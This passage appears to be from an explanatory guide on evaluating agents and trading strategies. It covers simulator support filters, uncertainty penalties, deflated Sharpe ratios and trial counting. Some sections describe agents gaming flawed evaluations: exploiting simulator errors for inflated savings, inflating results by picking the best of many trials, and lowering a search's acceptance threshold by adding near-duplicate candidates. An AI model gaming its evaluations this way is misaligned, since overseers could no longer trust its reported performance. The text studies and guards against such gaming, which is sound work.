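- A neural network with three hidden layers predicts next month's return from 920 inputs, built from 94 company characteristics, eight economic indicators and 74 industries. It first trained on 1957 to 1974, with 1975 to 1986 used to choose its settings.
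- A pair of competing networks, tested on 7,904 stocks with fuller data, consists of one that prices stocks and one that searches for stocks the first prices badly.
- IPCA (instrumented principal component analysis) is a linear model that explains returns through six hidden factors.
- A conditional autoencoder does a similar job with a neural network.

Each month, the researchers sorted stocks into ten groups by a model's output, bought the top group and bet against the bottom one, weighting larger companies more heavily. They then repeated the test with restrictions, one of which excluded microcaps, which they define as companies smaller than the 20th percentile of those on the New York Stock Exchange. This removed far more than 20 percent of all stocks (64 percent in 1987 and 39 percent in 2017) because companies on other exchanges tend to be smaller.

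The table gives monthly returns after subtracting what each strategy would have earned from its exposure to six well-known sources of return, such as the overall market and company size.

| Model | Adjusted return, all stocks | Adjusted return, no microcaps | Sharpe ratio, all stocks | Sharpe ratio, no microcaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.92% | 0.31% | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Competing networks | 1.87% | 0.55% | 1.23 | 0.84 |
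| IPCA | 0.62% | 0.61% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.75% | 0.39% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The competing networks had by far the best results when all stocks were included, but excluding microcaps cut their adjusted return by 70 percent and put them behind IPCA. Anyone choosing a model from the unfiltered results would have picked the one that gained most from stocks that are hard to trade.

Two more restrictions dealt with financial distress. One kept only companies with a credit rating, and the other also removed the year before and the year after any downgrade. In a companion test of the three-layer network, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, in *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, report these monthly returns:

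| Stocks included | Return | Adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.58% | 0.99% |
| No microcaps | 1.04% | 0.35% |
| Rated companies only | 1.06% | 0.51% |
| Rated, no downgrade periods | 0.79% | 0.30% |

The last adjusted return is not statistically distinguishable from zero. No trader could have applied that filter, since nobody knows a year ahead which companies a rating agency will downgrade. The filter still helps show where the profit came from.

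The network's profit was also concentrated in turbulent periods. Its monthly return was about 1.65 percentage points higher after months in which expected market volatility was above its median, with other market conditions controlled for. A filter can therefore remove turbulent periods as well as assets.

The filters also reduced the returns of simpler methods. Advisor Perspectives' *the promise of machine learning* (2023) summarizes the study as finding a similar proportional loss for traditional methods, so the fall in the network's return overstates the loss specific to the network. The appendix allows a direct comparison for portfolios that put equal money into every stock. Excluding microcaps cut the network's monthly return from 2.47 to 1.24 percent and that of an ordinary regression from 1.22 to 0.47 percent. The network's lead shrank by roughly two-fifths, from about 1.25 to 0.77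 percentage points, while its own return halved.

Retraining the network only on larger companies recovered some of the loss, raising its equal-weighted return on them from 1.24 to 1.51 percent. Part of the loss had come from training on smaller companies, whose stocks behave differently.

The models remained somewhat profitable under the restrictions. The stocks they recommended buying still did well, most of the models kept working after 2001, and the three-layer network's worst fall from a peak was 35 percent, compared with 49 percent for the market. But little profit was left after trading costs. Without microcaps, only IPCA's adjusted return exceeded its estimated trading costs, at 0.61 percent a month against 0.57.

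### Scoring how well data support the simulator

A simulator's estimates are less reliable in situations its builders had little data about. An agent that looks for the lowest simulated price will tend to pick suppliers whose prices the simulator underestimates, and the fewer the records, the more it appears to save. Suppose ten suppliers charge the same average price for an order, and individual quotes vary around it with a standard deviation of $12. If the simulator estimates each supplier's price from four records, each estimate has a standard error of $6. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten estimates will be, on average, $9.23 below the true average price. With 400 records per supplier, it will be 92 cents below.

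Engineers can score the support for a situation in several ways.

The company counts its real records of past purchases from a supplier. This is easy to explain, but it treats a ten-year-old record like one from last week, and an order for fifty bolts like one for ten thousand.

**Distance from recorded data.** If situations rarely repeat exactly, engineers can measure how far a simulated one lies from the nearest real one:

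$$d(s,a) = \min_i \left\lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s_i,a_i) \right\rVert$$

Here $\phi$ turns a situation and action into a list of numbers, and $i$ runs over the real records. A simulated order for 10,000 bolts is far from the data if every recorded order was for fewer than 100. Somebody has to decide how much a difference in quantity counts relative to a difference in date, and the scores depend on that choice.

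**Disagreement between models.** Engineers train several models on the same records, starting each from different random values. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to diverge where they are scarce. *MOBODY* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, uses seven models. If $\hat{s}'_{j,k}$ is model $j$'s prediction for feature $k$ of the next situation, and $\bar{s}'_k$ is the average prediction, its score is the largest standard deviation across features:

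$$u(s,a) = \max_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\hat{s}'_{j,k} - \bar{s}'_k\right)^2}$$

If three models predict that a bolt will cost 8, 11 and 14 cents, the score for price is 2.4 cents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of disagreement to a shortage of data rather than randomness in the world. A supplier with erratic prices can still be well supported if it has thousands of records, because the models will agree about its average price.

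Filtering uses only the ranking of the scores, so they can be useful even if their dollar values are inaccurate. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that in a learned model of a walking robot, disagreement ranked errors correctly but did not measure their size accurately.

### Filtering the purchasing agent's lead

Let $r_i(\pi)$ and $r_i(\pi_0)$ be the agent's and the script's net savings on order $i$, let $n_i$ be the smaller of the record counts for the suppliers the two buyers chose, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The filtered lead is the average over orders that pass:

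$$L_\tau = \frac{\sum_{i:\,n_i \ge \tau}\left[r_i(\pi) - r_i(\pi_0)\right]}{\left|\{i : n_i \ge \tau\}\right|}$$

The company keeps or removes each order for both buyers, so it always compares them on the same orders. It also uses only the records, never the savings, to decide which orders to remove. If it removed orders because the agent did suspiciously well on them, the agent's lead would fall even if all of it were real.

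The company sets the threshold at 20 records before looking at the results. A tenth of orders fall below it, nearly always because the agent picked a supplier with few records. On those orders the agent leads by an average of $9, which contributes 90 cents to the overall lead of $1.50. The other nine-tenths contribute 60 cents, so the agent's average lead on them is $0.60 / 0.9$, or about 67 cents.

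| Minimum records | Orders kept | Agent's lead on them | Contribution to overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 10 | 95% | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| **20 (chosen in advance)** | **90%** | **$0.67** | **$0.60** |
| 50 | 75% | $0.64 | $0.48 |
| 100 | 55% | $0.65 | $0.36 |

Fixing the threshold in advance stops the company from picking the one that gives the answer it hoped for. The other rows show whether the answer depends on the threshold. Here the lead falls quickly and then levels off, which suggests that the remaining 67 cents does not come from thin records. If the lead had kept falling toward zero as the threshold rose, the company should have doubted the 67 cents as well. Stricter thresholds also leave fewer orders, which makes the estimate of the lead noisier. If the lead on 1,000 orders has a standard error of 25 cents, and the kept orders vary as much as the rest,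 the standard error is 26 cents for the 900 orders that pass at 20 records and 34 cents for the 550 that pass at 100.

Dropping orders only reassesses past scores. To find out what the agent would do without these suppliers, the company can block them and run the agent again. This is closer to a liquidity filter, which makes the strategy choose from the assets that remain. Suppose the agent then leads by 50 cents on the affected tenth of orders. Its overall lead is 65 cents, and the company could deploy the policy that earned it.

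Longer tasks are harder to filter because one badly modeled step can affect everything after it. If each step independently has a 5 percent chance of weak support, about 40 percent of ten-step episodes will contain at least one such step. Removing all of those episodes may leave mostly easy ones. Engineers can instead rerun both policies with a rule that switches to the reference policy whenever support is weak, as long as the reference policy stays in well-supported situations.

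### Penalizing uncertainty during training

A filter changes the company's estimate but leaves the agent as it was, still inclined to buy from suppliers with suspiciously low prices. Engineers can discourage this during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The uncertainty score $u$ is usually disagreement between models, and $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract from the reward for each unit of $u$. The method comes from *MOPO* (2020), which trains policies in a simulator learned from a fixed set of records. Suppose one supplier offers a simulated saving of $12 with an uncertainty of $6, and another offers $5 with an uncertainty of $0.60. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalized savings are $6.00 and $4.40, so the agent chooses the first supplier. With $\lambda = 2$, they are $0 and $3.80, so it chooses the second.

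If $u$ is never smaller than the distance between the simulator's predictions and the real distribution of outcomes, as *WOMBET* (2026) assumes, then with a suitable $\lambda$ the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return. Under similar assumptions, MOPO's policy does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small. Nobody can check the assumption about $u$ where there are no data. Disagreement that ranks errors correctly but understates them can be good enough for a filter, but it doesn't satisfy this assumption.

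There is some evidence from robotics that it works. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes using the penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced that training setup and compared reward in the learned simulator with reward in a separate physics simulation. A larger $\lambda$ narrowed the gap between the two, but it also lowered the reward in the learned simulator. A smaller gap is not useful if the policy just performs worse in both simulators.

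Too much caution causes other problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records include it. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) warns that a penalty can do further harm where the simulator already underestimates the reward. Its method instead samples uncertain simulated experience less often during training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models more conservatively on recorded data can increase reward hacking when they later continue training online.

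The company can use both methods by training with a penalty based on disagreement among the models, then filtering the finished agent's scores by record count. The test needs a different measure because training may have taught the agent to find suppliers that all the models get wrong in the same way.

### Learning blind spots from people

Models trained on the same data can agree and be wrong when the data omit something important. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to find such errors. In their example, a car learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. To the car, an ambulance looks like any large white vehicle, so it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as a situation, as the agent perceives it, where the agent's action would be unacceptable in at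 least one real situation that looks the same to it.

Their method learns from an overseer who can see the difference and who either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. Both kinds of feedback are ambiguous. Ten acceptable encounters with white vehicles don't prove that the eleventh won't be an ambulance, and a demonstrator who acts differently from the agent may just have chosen another good action. The method therefore uses a statistical procedure to estimate how unreliable the labels are, then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations nobody has labeled. This can work only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives, such as a vehicle's size or color.

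Researchers tested the method on modified versions of two simple video games, with a program as the overseer. In the game Catcher, where the overseer objected only to serious mistakes, the classifier scored 0.52 out of 1 on new situations after learning from corrections and 0.15 to 0.27 after learning from demonstrations. Both missed blind spots and false alarms lower the score. Good demonstrators avoid danger, so their demonstrations contain few examples of it.

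In Flappy Bird, an agent that never asked for help averaged −316 points and one that always asked averaged 13. An agent that learned its blind spots from corrections asked 14 percent of the time and averaged −125. When the overseer gave demonstrations and then reviewed the choices where the agent differed, the agent asked 5 percent of the time and averaged −373, which was worse than never asking.

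Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues extended this work in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) by testing demonstrators who made acceptable but imperfect choices. The labels became more varied, and the accuracy of the label-cleaning step in Catcher rose from 48 to 93 percent. But the agent's reward when it could ask for help fell from 45 to −10, because the system now underestimated how common blind spots were and asked too rarely.

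MOBODY is a later method for training an agent to act in an environment that behaves differently from the one most of its data came from. It uses recorded data from both environments and needs no human overseer. That saves effort, but disagreement between its seven models won't reveal a feature missing from all the data. The purchasing company would have the same problem if a supplier with 500 records changed owners last month and the database had no field for ownership. The supplier would pass every support check, but an experienced buyer watching the agent would stop the order.

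### When rare situations are where skill matters

A filter may discard the agent's best work. Finding a good supplier that the company has hardly used is a valuable skill, but the company has few records of such suppliers. The same problem arises with small companies that few analysts follow, where a good model may find real bargains.

Azevedo and colleagues provide some evidence for this in finance. They tested nine machine-learning strategies on US stocks from 2005 to 2021. Excluding small or costly-to-trade stocks reduced trading costs, but on average it reduced returns before costs by more, so returns after costs fell. The best strategy without any such filter earned 1.39 percent a month after costs. They think their conclusions differ from Avramov's partly because trading costs have fallen sharply over the past two decades. But their cost estimates come from bid-ask spreads, so they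 may be too low for an investor whose large orders move the prices of small stocks.

Excluding orders marks the reward on them as unverified but doesn't show that it is false. The company should therefore report both the 67-cent lead on well-supported orders and the $9 lead on the remaining tenth, which it can't yet confirm. If the $9 lead is real, the overall lead is $1.50. If the agent only matches the script on those orders, the overall lead is 60 cents. The agent would have to do $6 worse than the script on them before its overall lead disappeared.

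Excluding orders can also hide losses. An agent that handles ordinary orders well may be reckless with unfamiliar suppliers, and a report on only the other 90 percent of orders would not show this. If the company plans to let the agent buy from these suppliers, it needs evidence about them. Requesting twenty fresh quotes from each of fifty poorly recorded suppliers would cost $200 at 20 cents a request and bring all of them up to the threshold. Because written quotes are binding, they would largely settle the price, but not whether the parts arrive.

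## Discounting the best result for the number of attempts

On orders from well-recorded suppliers, the purchasing agent still beats the scripted buyer by 67 cents. But the company chose this agent from 50 checkpoints saved during training because it had the largest lead in the repaired simulator, with the charges and the filter in place. The scores are noisy, and the highest of 50 is likely to be partly luck, so the company would probably have found a lead that looked good even if no checkpoint were better than the scripted buyer.

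Finance researchers devised the standard corrections for the luck involved in picking the best of many results. The arithmetic holds for any noisy score, but applying it to trained agents is mostly an analogy.

### How well the best of many equal candidates scores

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, generated about four years of random daily prices and searched them for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule set the day to trade, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which was significant at the 1 percent level in a standard test that did not account for the search. No rule could have had a real advantage, because the prices were random. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) reports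 a similar demonstration, in which the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on the prices that followed.

To calculate the size of this effect, suppose $N$ candidates all have a true lead of zero, and their measured leads contain independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In units of $\sigma$, a measured lead is below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. All $N$ are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^N$.

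Let $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$, the score that a single candidate exceeds with probability $1/N$. Let $b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$, which it exceeds with a probability smaller by a factor of $e \approx 2.718$. Far out in the tail of the normal curve, these probabilities shrink roughly exponentially, so a candidate exceeds $a + (b-a)z$ with probability of about $e^{-z}/N$. For the highest score this gives

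$$P\left(\max \le a + (b-a)z\right) \approx \left(1 - \frac{e^{-z}}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-e^{-z}}$$

The right-hand side is the Gumbel distribution. Its mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$, so Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected highest score as

$$K(N) = a + \gamma(b-a)$$

Multiplying by $\sigma$ converts this back into dollars. Suppose the company measures each checkpoint on a separate batch of about 700 well-supported orders. The noise in each lead is then about 30 cents.

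| Checkpoints tried | $K(N)$ | Expected best lead from luck alone | Lead that luck exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.00 | $0.49 |
| 10 | 1.57 | $0.47 | $0.77 |
| **50** | **2.28** | **$0.68** | **$0.92** |
| 100 | 2.53 | $0.76 | $0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | $0.98 | $1.17 |

The best of 50 checkpoints that are no better than the script should still appear to lead it by about 68 cents, so the agent's 67-cent lead is no more than luck would give. A checkpoint with no real lead scores that high only 1.3 percent of the time, so 67 cents would have been good evidence if the company had chosen this checkpoint before scoring it. But the best of 50 such checkpoints scores that high 47 percent of the time.

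The threshold grows slowly with the number of attempts $N$, at most as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Going from 50 checkpoints to 1,000 raises it by less than 50%, whereas doubling the noise doubles it. A rough count of attempts is therefore good enough, but the company needs an accurate estimate of the noise.

A trading strategy's Sharpe ratio is noisier when estimated from a shorter price history. With $y$ years of returns, the estimate has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, the best of 45 independent variations is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of them has any skill.

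### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a test that corrects for selection and also for returns that are not normally distributed:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{\left(\widehat{SR} - SR_0\right)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

- $\widehat{SR}$ is the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, which means per day if the returns are daily.
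- $N$ is the number of trials, and $V$ is the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
- $T$ is the number of returns in the sample.
- $s$ is the skewness of the winner's returns. It is zero for symmetric returns and negative if extreme losses outweigh extreme gains.
- $k$ is their kurtosis, which measures how much extreme returns contribute to the variation. It is 3 for a normal distribution.

The formula measures how many standard errors the winner is above the luck threshold $SR_0$, then converts that distance to a probability. By convention, a strategy passes at a probability of 0.95. Skewness and kurtosis matter most for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally take large losses. For a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10 make the standard error about 31 percent larger than with normally distributed returns.

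A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was only $SR_0$ would score lower than this one 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has a 95 percent chance of being real, a confusion that López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list among five common errors in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*.

### A search that records its own trials

The formula needs $N$ and $V$, but researchers rarely record either. Gencay solved this by requiring the language-model agent that searched for strategies to run every candidate through one evaluation program, which logged each result in a trial ledger.

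In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks, and the ledger reached 102 trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The luck threshold was 1.21, and five years of data give a standard error of about 0.45. The strategy was therefore 1.07 standard errors above the threshold, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025 it earned 4.7 percent in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8 percent.

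The best strategy from a second search with Claude Sonnet 5 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and a deflated score of 0.18, and it lost 29 percent in the later years.

The discount for the number of attempts should apply only to strategies that the search produced. Holding all the stocks is a single strategy chosen in advance, so it scores 0.99. Discounting it for the agent's 102 trials would wrongly give it a deflated score of 0.45.

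Researchers without such a complete record have to approximate. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the ledger held 545 trials when the main strategies were tested, but most measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the researchers calculated $V$ from theory. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates $V$ from the seven variants that could still be rerun, although the documented trials also varied other things.

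### Haircuts

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, instead ask how large a Sharpe ratio from a single test would be equally convincing. Their calculation has three steps. The first converts the Sharpe ratio to a p-value, $p_S$, the probability that one strategy with no skill would look at least this good (or this bad, since a trader could bet the other way). The second finds the probability that the best of $N$ independent strategies would do so:

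$$p_M = 1 - (1 - p_S)^N$$

The third converts $p_M$ back to a Sharpe ratio. For example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. If that ratio was the best of 200 attempts, the adjusted p-value is 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. The discount, or haircut, is about 60 percent.

Investors often cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu applied their method to three well-known stock strategies and found that the right discount varies widely.

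| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Haircut, 10 trials | Haircut, 50 trials | Haircut, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Buying recent winners | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against risky shares | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The purchasing agent's lead is 2.2 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.026. Adjusting for 50 checkpoints raises the p-value to 0.73, which converts back to a lead of about 11 cents. A lead of that size from a single test would be equally persuasive, but it is not an estimate of the agent's true lead.

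A company choosing several agents for different jobs also has to decide which kind of error to limit. The strictest approach limits the chance of approving even one agent with no skill. Harvey and Liu prefer to limit the expected share of approved strategies that have no skill. In their example of six strategies, five pass if each is tested alone. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest strict one, passes one, and Holm's less conservative version passes two. BHY, the method they recommend, passes four.

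All of these methods need a count of attempts. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, instead model how researchers behave. In their model, a researcher has a sound strategy but needs a Sharpe ratio above some minimum to get it approved. If the backtest falls short, the researcher tweaks the strategy until it passes, and every accepted tweak makes its real performance slightly worse. For true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 and a minimum of about 0.7, the backtest overstates performance by a factor of about two. The popular 50 percent cut is therefore reasonable in that range, though Harvey and Liu show it is a poor general rule. An engineer who adjusts an agent's reward until the agent meets a launch target behaves much like the researcher in this model.

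### Counting trials in agent training

A trial is any scored version that the company would have chosen if it had scored best. Different seeds or checkpoints therefore count as separate trials only if the company chooses among them by score.

| What varies | Counts as trials if the company... | Doesn't count if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Keeps the one with the best score | Commits to the last one before scoring any |
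| Random seeds | Reports the best seed | Reports the average over all seeds |
| Prompts | Keeps the wording that scored best | Fixes the wording before scoring |
| Reward variants | Trains with several and keeps the best agent | Chooses one before seeing any results |
| Simulator settings and filters | Picks the setting that gives the largest lead | Sets them in advance |

The company chose its filter threshold of 20 records before looking at the results, so the filter adds no trials. But if it had tried four reward variants with five seeds each and saved 50 checkpoints from every run, the winner would be the best of 1,000 checkpoints, and the expected lead from luck alone would be 98 cents.

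The right number of trials to count can be debatable. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) counts 14,580 trials, from 2,916 configurations with five seeds each, and gives 145,800 as the count under the most adverse reading. This tenfold increase in $N$ raises $K(N)$ by only about 13 percent.

Leaving out the failures does far more damage. Bailey and colleagues compare it to a mailing-list fraud. A swindler tells half the people on a list that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct forecast. If the list starts with 10,240 people, after ten rounds there are ten who have seen only correct predictions. The swindler's record looks excellent to them because they don't know about the other letters.

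Engineers should therefore log trials automatically, as they happen. Each entry should include the configuration, seed, score and number of episodes. Saving each episode's result as well lets engineers calculate how strongly the trials are correlated. Runs stopped because of poor early scores belong in the log, since they would have continued if they had scored better. A run that crashed before producing any score doesn't count, because it could not have been the best result.

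Gencay suggests a similar approach for coding agents, which is to judge the final program on hidden tests while accounting for how many candidate programs the agent scored on the visible ones. Gencay has not tried the method outside finance.

### When the trials resemble each other

The formula for $K(N)$ assumes independent trials, but neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Their scores also share noise if the company tests them all on the same orders. In the search through random prices, the best of 8,800 trading rules did only about as well as the best of 100 independent rules would by luck, because many of the rules made almost the same trades.

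If the noise in every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected best score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;K(N)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for the company's 50 checkpoints falls from 68 to 48 cents. The agent's 67 cents now exceeds it, but the evidence is still weak. The shared noise raises or lowers all 50 scores together, and checkpoints with no real lead would produce a best score of at least 67 cents about 20 percent of the time.

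Some researchers replace $N$ with an effective number of independent trials, as *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) does. A common formula is the Kish size, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trials:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\bar\rho}$$

The Kish effective sample size would set the threshold too low because it was designed for averages. For 50 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.5, it gives about 2, but picking the best one benefits from as much luck as picking the best of about 11 independent checkpoints.

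### Putting the threshold inside the search

A correction applied at the end can show that a search found nothing, but only after the whole search has run. In a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gencay (2026) recalculated the threshold after every trial. A new strategy replaced the current best only if it beat that strategy and exceeded the threshold at that moment. The program checked the winner again at the end and reported that it had found nothing if the winner no longer passed.

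Gencay ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most of them with a budget of 100 candidates. The searches covered 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, and a small set of them added company accounts to the price data. Gencay fixed the rules, settings and main measure before the main runs. Of the 37 searches that used the threshold, 36 reported no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one.

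Gencay then used later years to test the strategy each search had selected. For searches that had reported nothing, this was the strategy they would otherwise have reported. In all 53 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero, including for the one strategy that passed, which had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58 and an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so they rule out only large profits.

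The program also stopped three searches early, once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Each search ended after eight or nine trials and cost about 10 cents instead of $1.80. Their later results were statistically indistinguishable from those of full searches.

Passing this threshold is easier than reaching a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. The strategy from the first study would have passed, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21. If all the candidates had been independent and had true Sharpe ratios of zero, the best would have exceeded the threshold in roughly 43 percent of searches. Only one search in 37 did, which suggests that the threshold was stricter than necessary to account for luck. One reason is that the candidates were not independent. About 100 trials were equivalent to between 10 and 32 independent ones by the Kish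 size, and to between six and eight by a measure that counts distinct patterns in the returns.

### How mediocre attempts lower the threshold

A threshold that depends on the search's record can be manipulated. Gencay shows that adding an average candidate usually lowers the threshold, and calls this effect variance dilution.

The threshold is $B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$. Suppose a search has made $N$ trials and then adds one whose score is exactly their average. The new trial adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the variance now divides that sum by $N$ instead of $N - 1$. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of

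$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

The extra trial also raises $K(N)$. Using the approximation $K(N) \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$, the relative increase is $1/(2N\ln N)$. Adding the two effects gives

$$\Delta \ln B \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

This is negative whenever $N$ is greater than $e$, so the threshold falls for any search with at least three trials.

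Suppose the purchasing company estimates its noise from the spread of the 50 measured leads, which is 30 cents. It then saves 50 more checkpoints that all score exactly the average. The spread falls to 21 cents while $K(N)$ rises from 2.28 to 2.53, so the threshold drops from 68 cents to 53. The agent's 67-cent lead now passes, although the agent hasn't changed. Saving checkpoints more often could unintentionally have much the same effect.

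Gencay tested two defenses. The *variance floor* is a minimum value for $V$, set in advance from earlier searches. The purchasing company could use its known measurement noise of 30 cents as a floor on the standard deviation, and the 50 extra checkpoints would then raise the threshold to 76 cents. The other is a threshold that can rise but never fall. This blocks dilution completely, but one early burst of widely scattered scores makes the test stricter for the rest of the search.

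To compare the two defenses, Gencay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average duplicates into each. The ordinary threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio, compared with 0.05 when it had a floor. After the duplicates were added, a new strategy passed in four of the 12 searches under the ordinary threshold, in one with the floor, and in one under the threshold that cannot fall.

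Only slight evidence suggests that a language model exploits the effect by itself. In searches with GPT-4.1, 69 percent of candidates were near-duplicates when the model could see an ordinary threshold, 65 percent when it could not see it, and 64 percent with a threshold that could not fall. Each setting had only three searches.

Replacing $N$ with the effective count (the Kish size) during the search would make manipulation easier, because duplicates lower the variance and also raise the average correlation, which lowers the effective count. Gencay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the effective count afterward.

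### Errors that every trial shares

Discounting for attempts cannot detect a simulator error that helps every candidate. Write the measured lead of checkpoint $i$ as

$$x_i = \theta_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is its real lead, $b$ is the false reward that all the checkpoints get from the simulator, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Adding the same $b$ to every score leaves the spread unchanged, so the threshold doesn't move, but the winner's score rises by the full amount.

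Before any repairs, the purchasing agent led by $5. Suppose all 50 checkpoints had profited equally from the unlimited stock, free quotes and unreliable prices. With a spread of 30 cents, the threshold would still have been 68 cents, and the agent would have passed by more than 14 standard deviations. Gencay's planted strategy, which could see the next day's returns, passed for the same reason. The company should therefore discount the score only after the repairs, charges and filter.

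An exploit that only one checkpoint discovers also passes. If 49 checkpoints have no real lead and one gains $5 from a flaw, that single score widens the spread to about 77 cents and raises the threshold to about $1.75. But the exploiting checkpoint is still far above the threshold. The correction is most useful against small false leads caused by noise and least able to stop large exploits.

### Rejecting agents with real skill

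A strict threshold also rejects good candidates. Gencay repeated the first study's search five times with 18 trials each. All five winning strategies made money in the later years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, yet their deflated scores were only 0.15 to 0.29. The strategies belonged to the same family and traded in the same years, so their profits were not five independent confirmations. But the rejections don't show that the strategies were worthless. Gencay estimates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to reach two standard errors above zero, even without any discount for the search.

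The second study can't show how often its threshold rejects real skill, because Gencay did not plant a profitable strategy for the searches to find.

The company can calculate this risk for its own test. To keep the chance of a lucky pass to 5 percent, it would have to require a lead of 92 cents from the best of 50 checkpoints. A checkpoint with a true lead of 67 cents would reach that threshold only about one time in five.

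The threshold can also be too high because checkpoints differ in skill. If the 50 measured leads have a standard deviation of 50 cents but measurement noise alone would produce 30, the rest of the spread reflects real differences. The threshold is $1.14 using the full spread and 68 cents using only the noise. The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the full spread, so it sets a higher threshold for a search that mixes good strategies with bad ones.

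A company with a simulator can often generate more orders, whereas traders can't rerun the past. With 10,000 well-supported orders per checkpoint, the noise falls from 30 cents to about 8, and the lead needed to pass falls from 92 cents to 24. An agent with a true simulated lead of 67 cents would then pass almost every time. But if the simulator only replays a fixed set of past orders, rerunning them adds no information about how the agent would handle others.

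## Testing on environments and periods kept out of training

The discount for attempts estimates how much luck inflated the winning score. If the company has orders that played no part in training or choosing the agent, it can measure that luck directly with an out-of-sample test. Suppose it generates 10,000 new orders from well-recorded suppliers and runs only the winning checkpoint and the scripted buyer on them. If the agent leads by 40 cents, with a standard error of 8 cents, then about 27 cents of its earlier 67-cent lead came from luck.

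The new orders came from the same simulator, so the 40 cents could still be simulator-only reward. An out-of-sample test can reveal different things depending on what the engineers held out. Traders routinely hold out periods of time, and roboticists routinely vary a simulator's parameters or move a policy to another simulator. These methods apply to agents that use tools mostly by analogy.

### Walk-forward testing

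Walk-forward testing keeps a trading model's data in chronological order. The model trains on the past, trades the next period, adds that period to its training data and repeats the process. Holding out a random sample of years wouldn't work, because a model trained on 2010 and 2012 has learned things about 2011 that nobody knew at the time.

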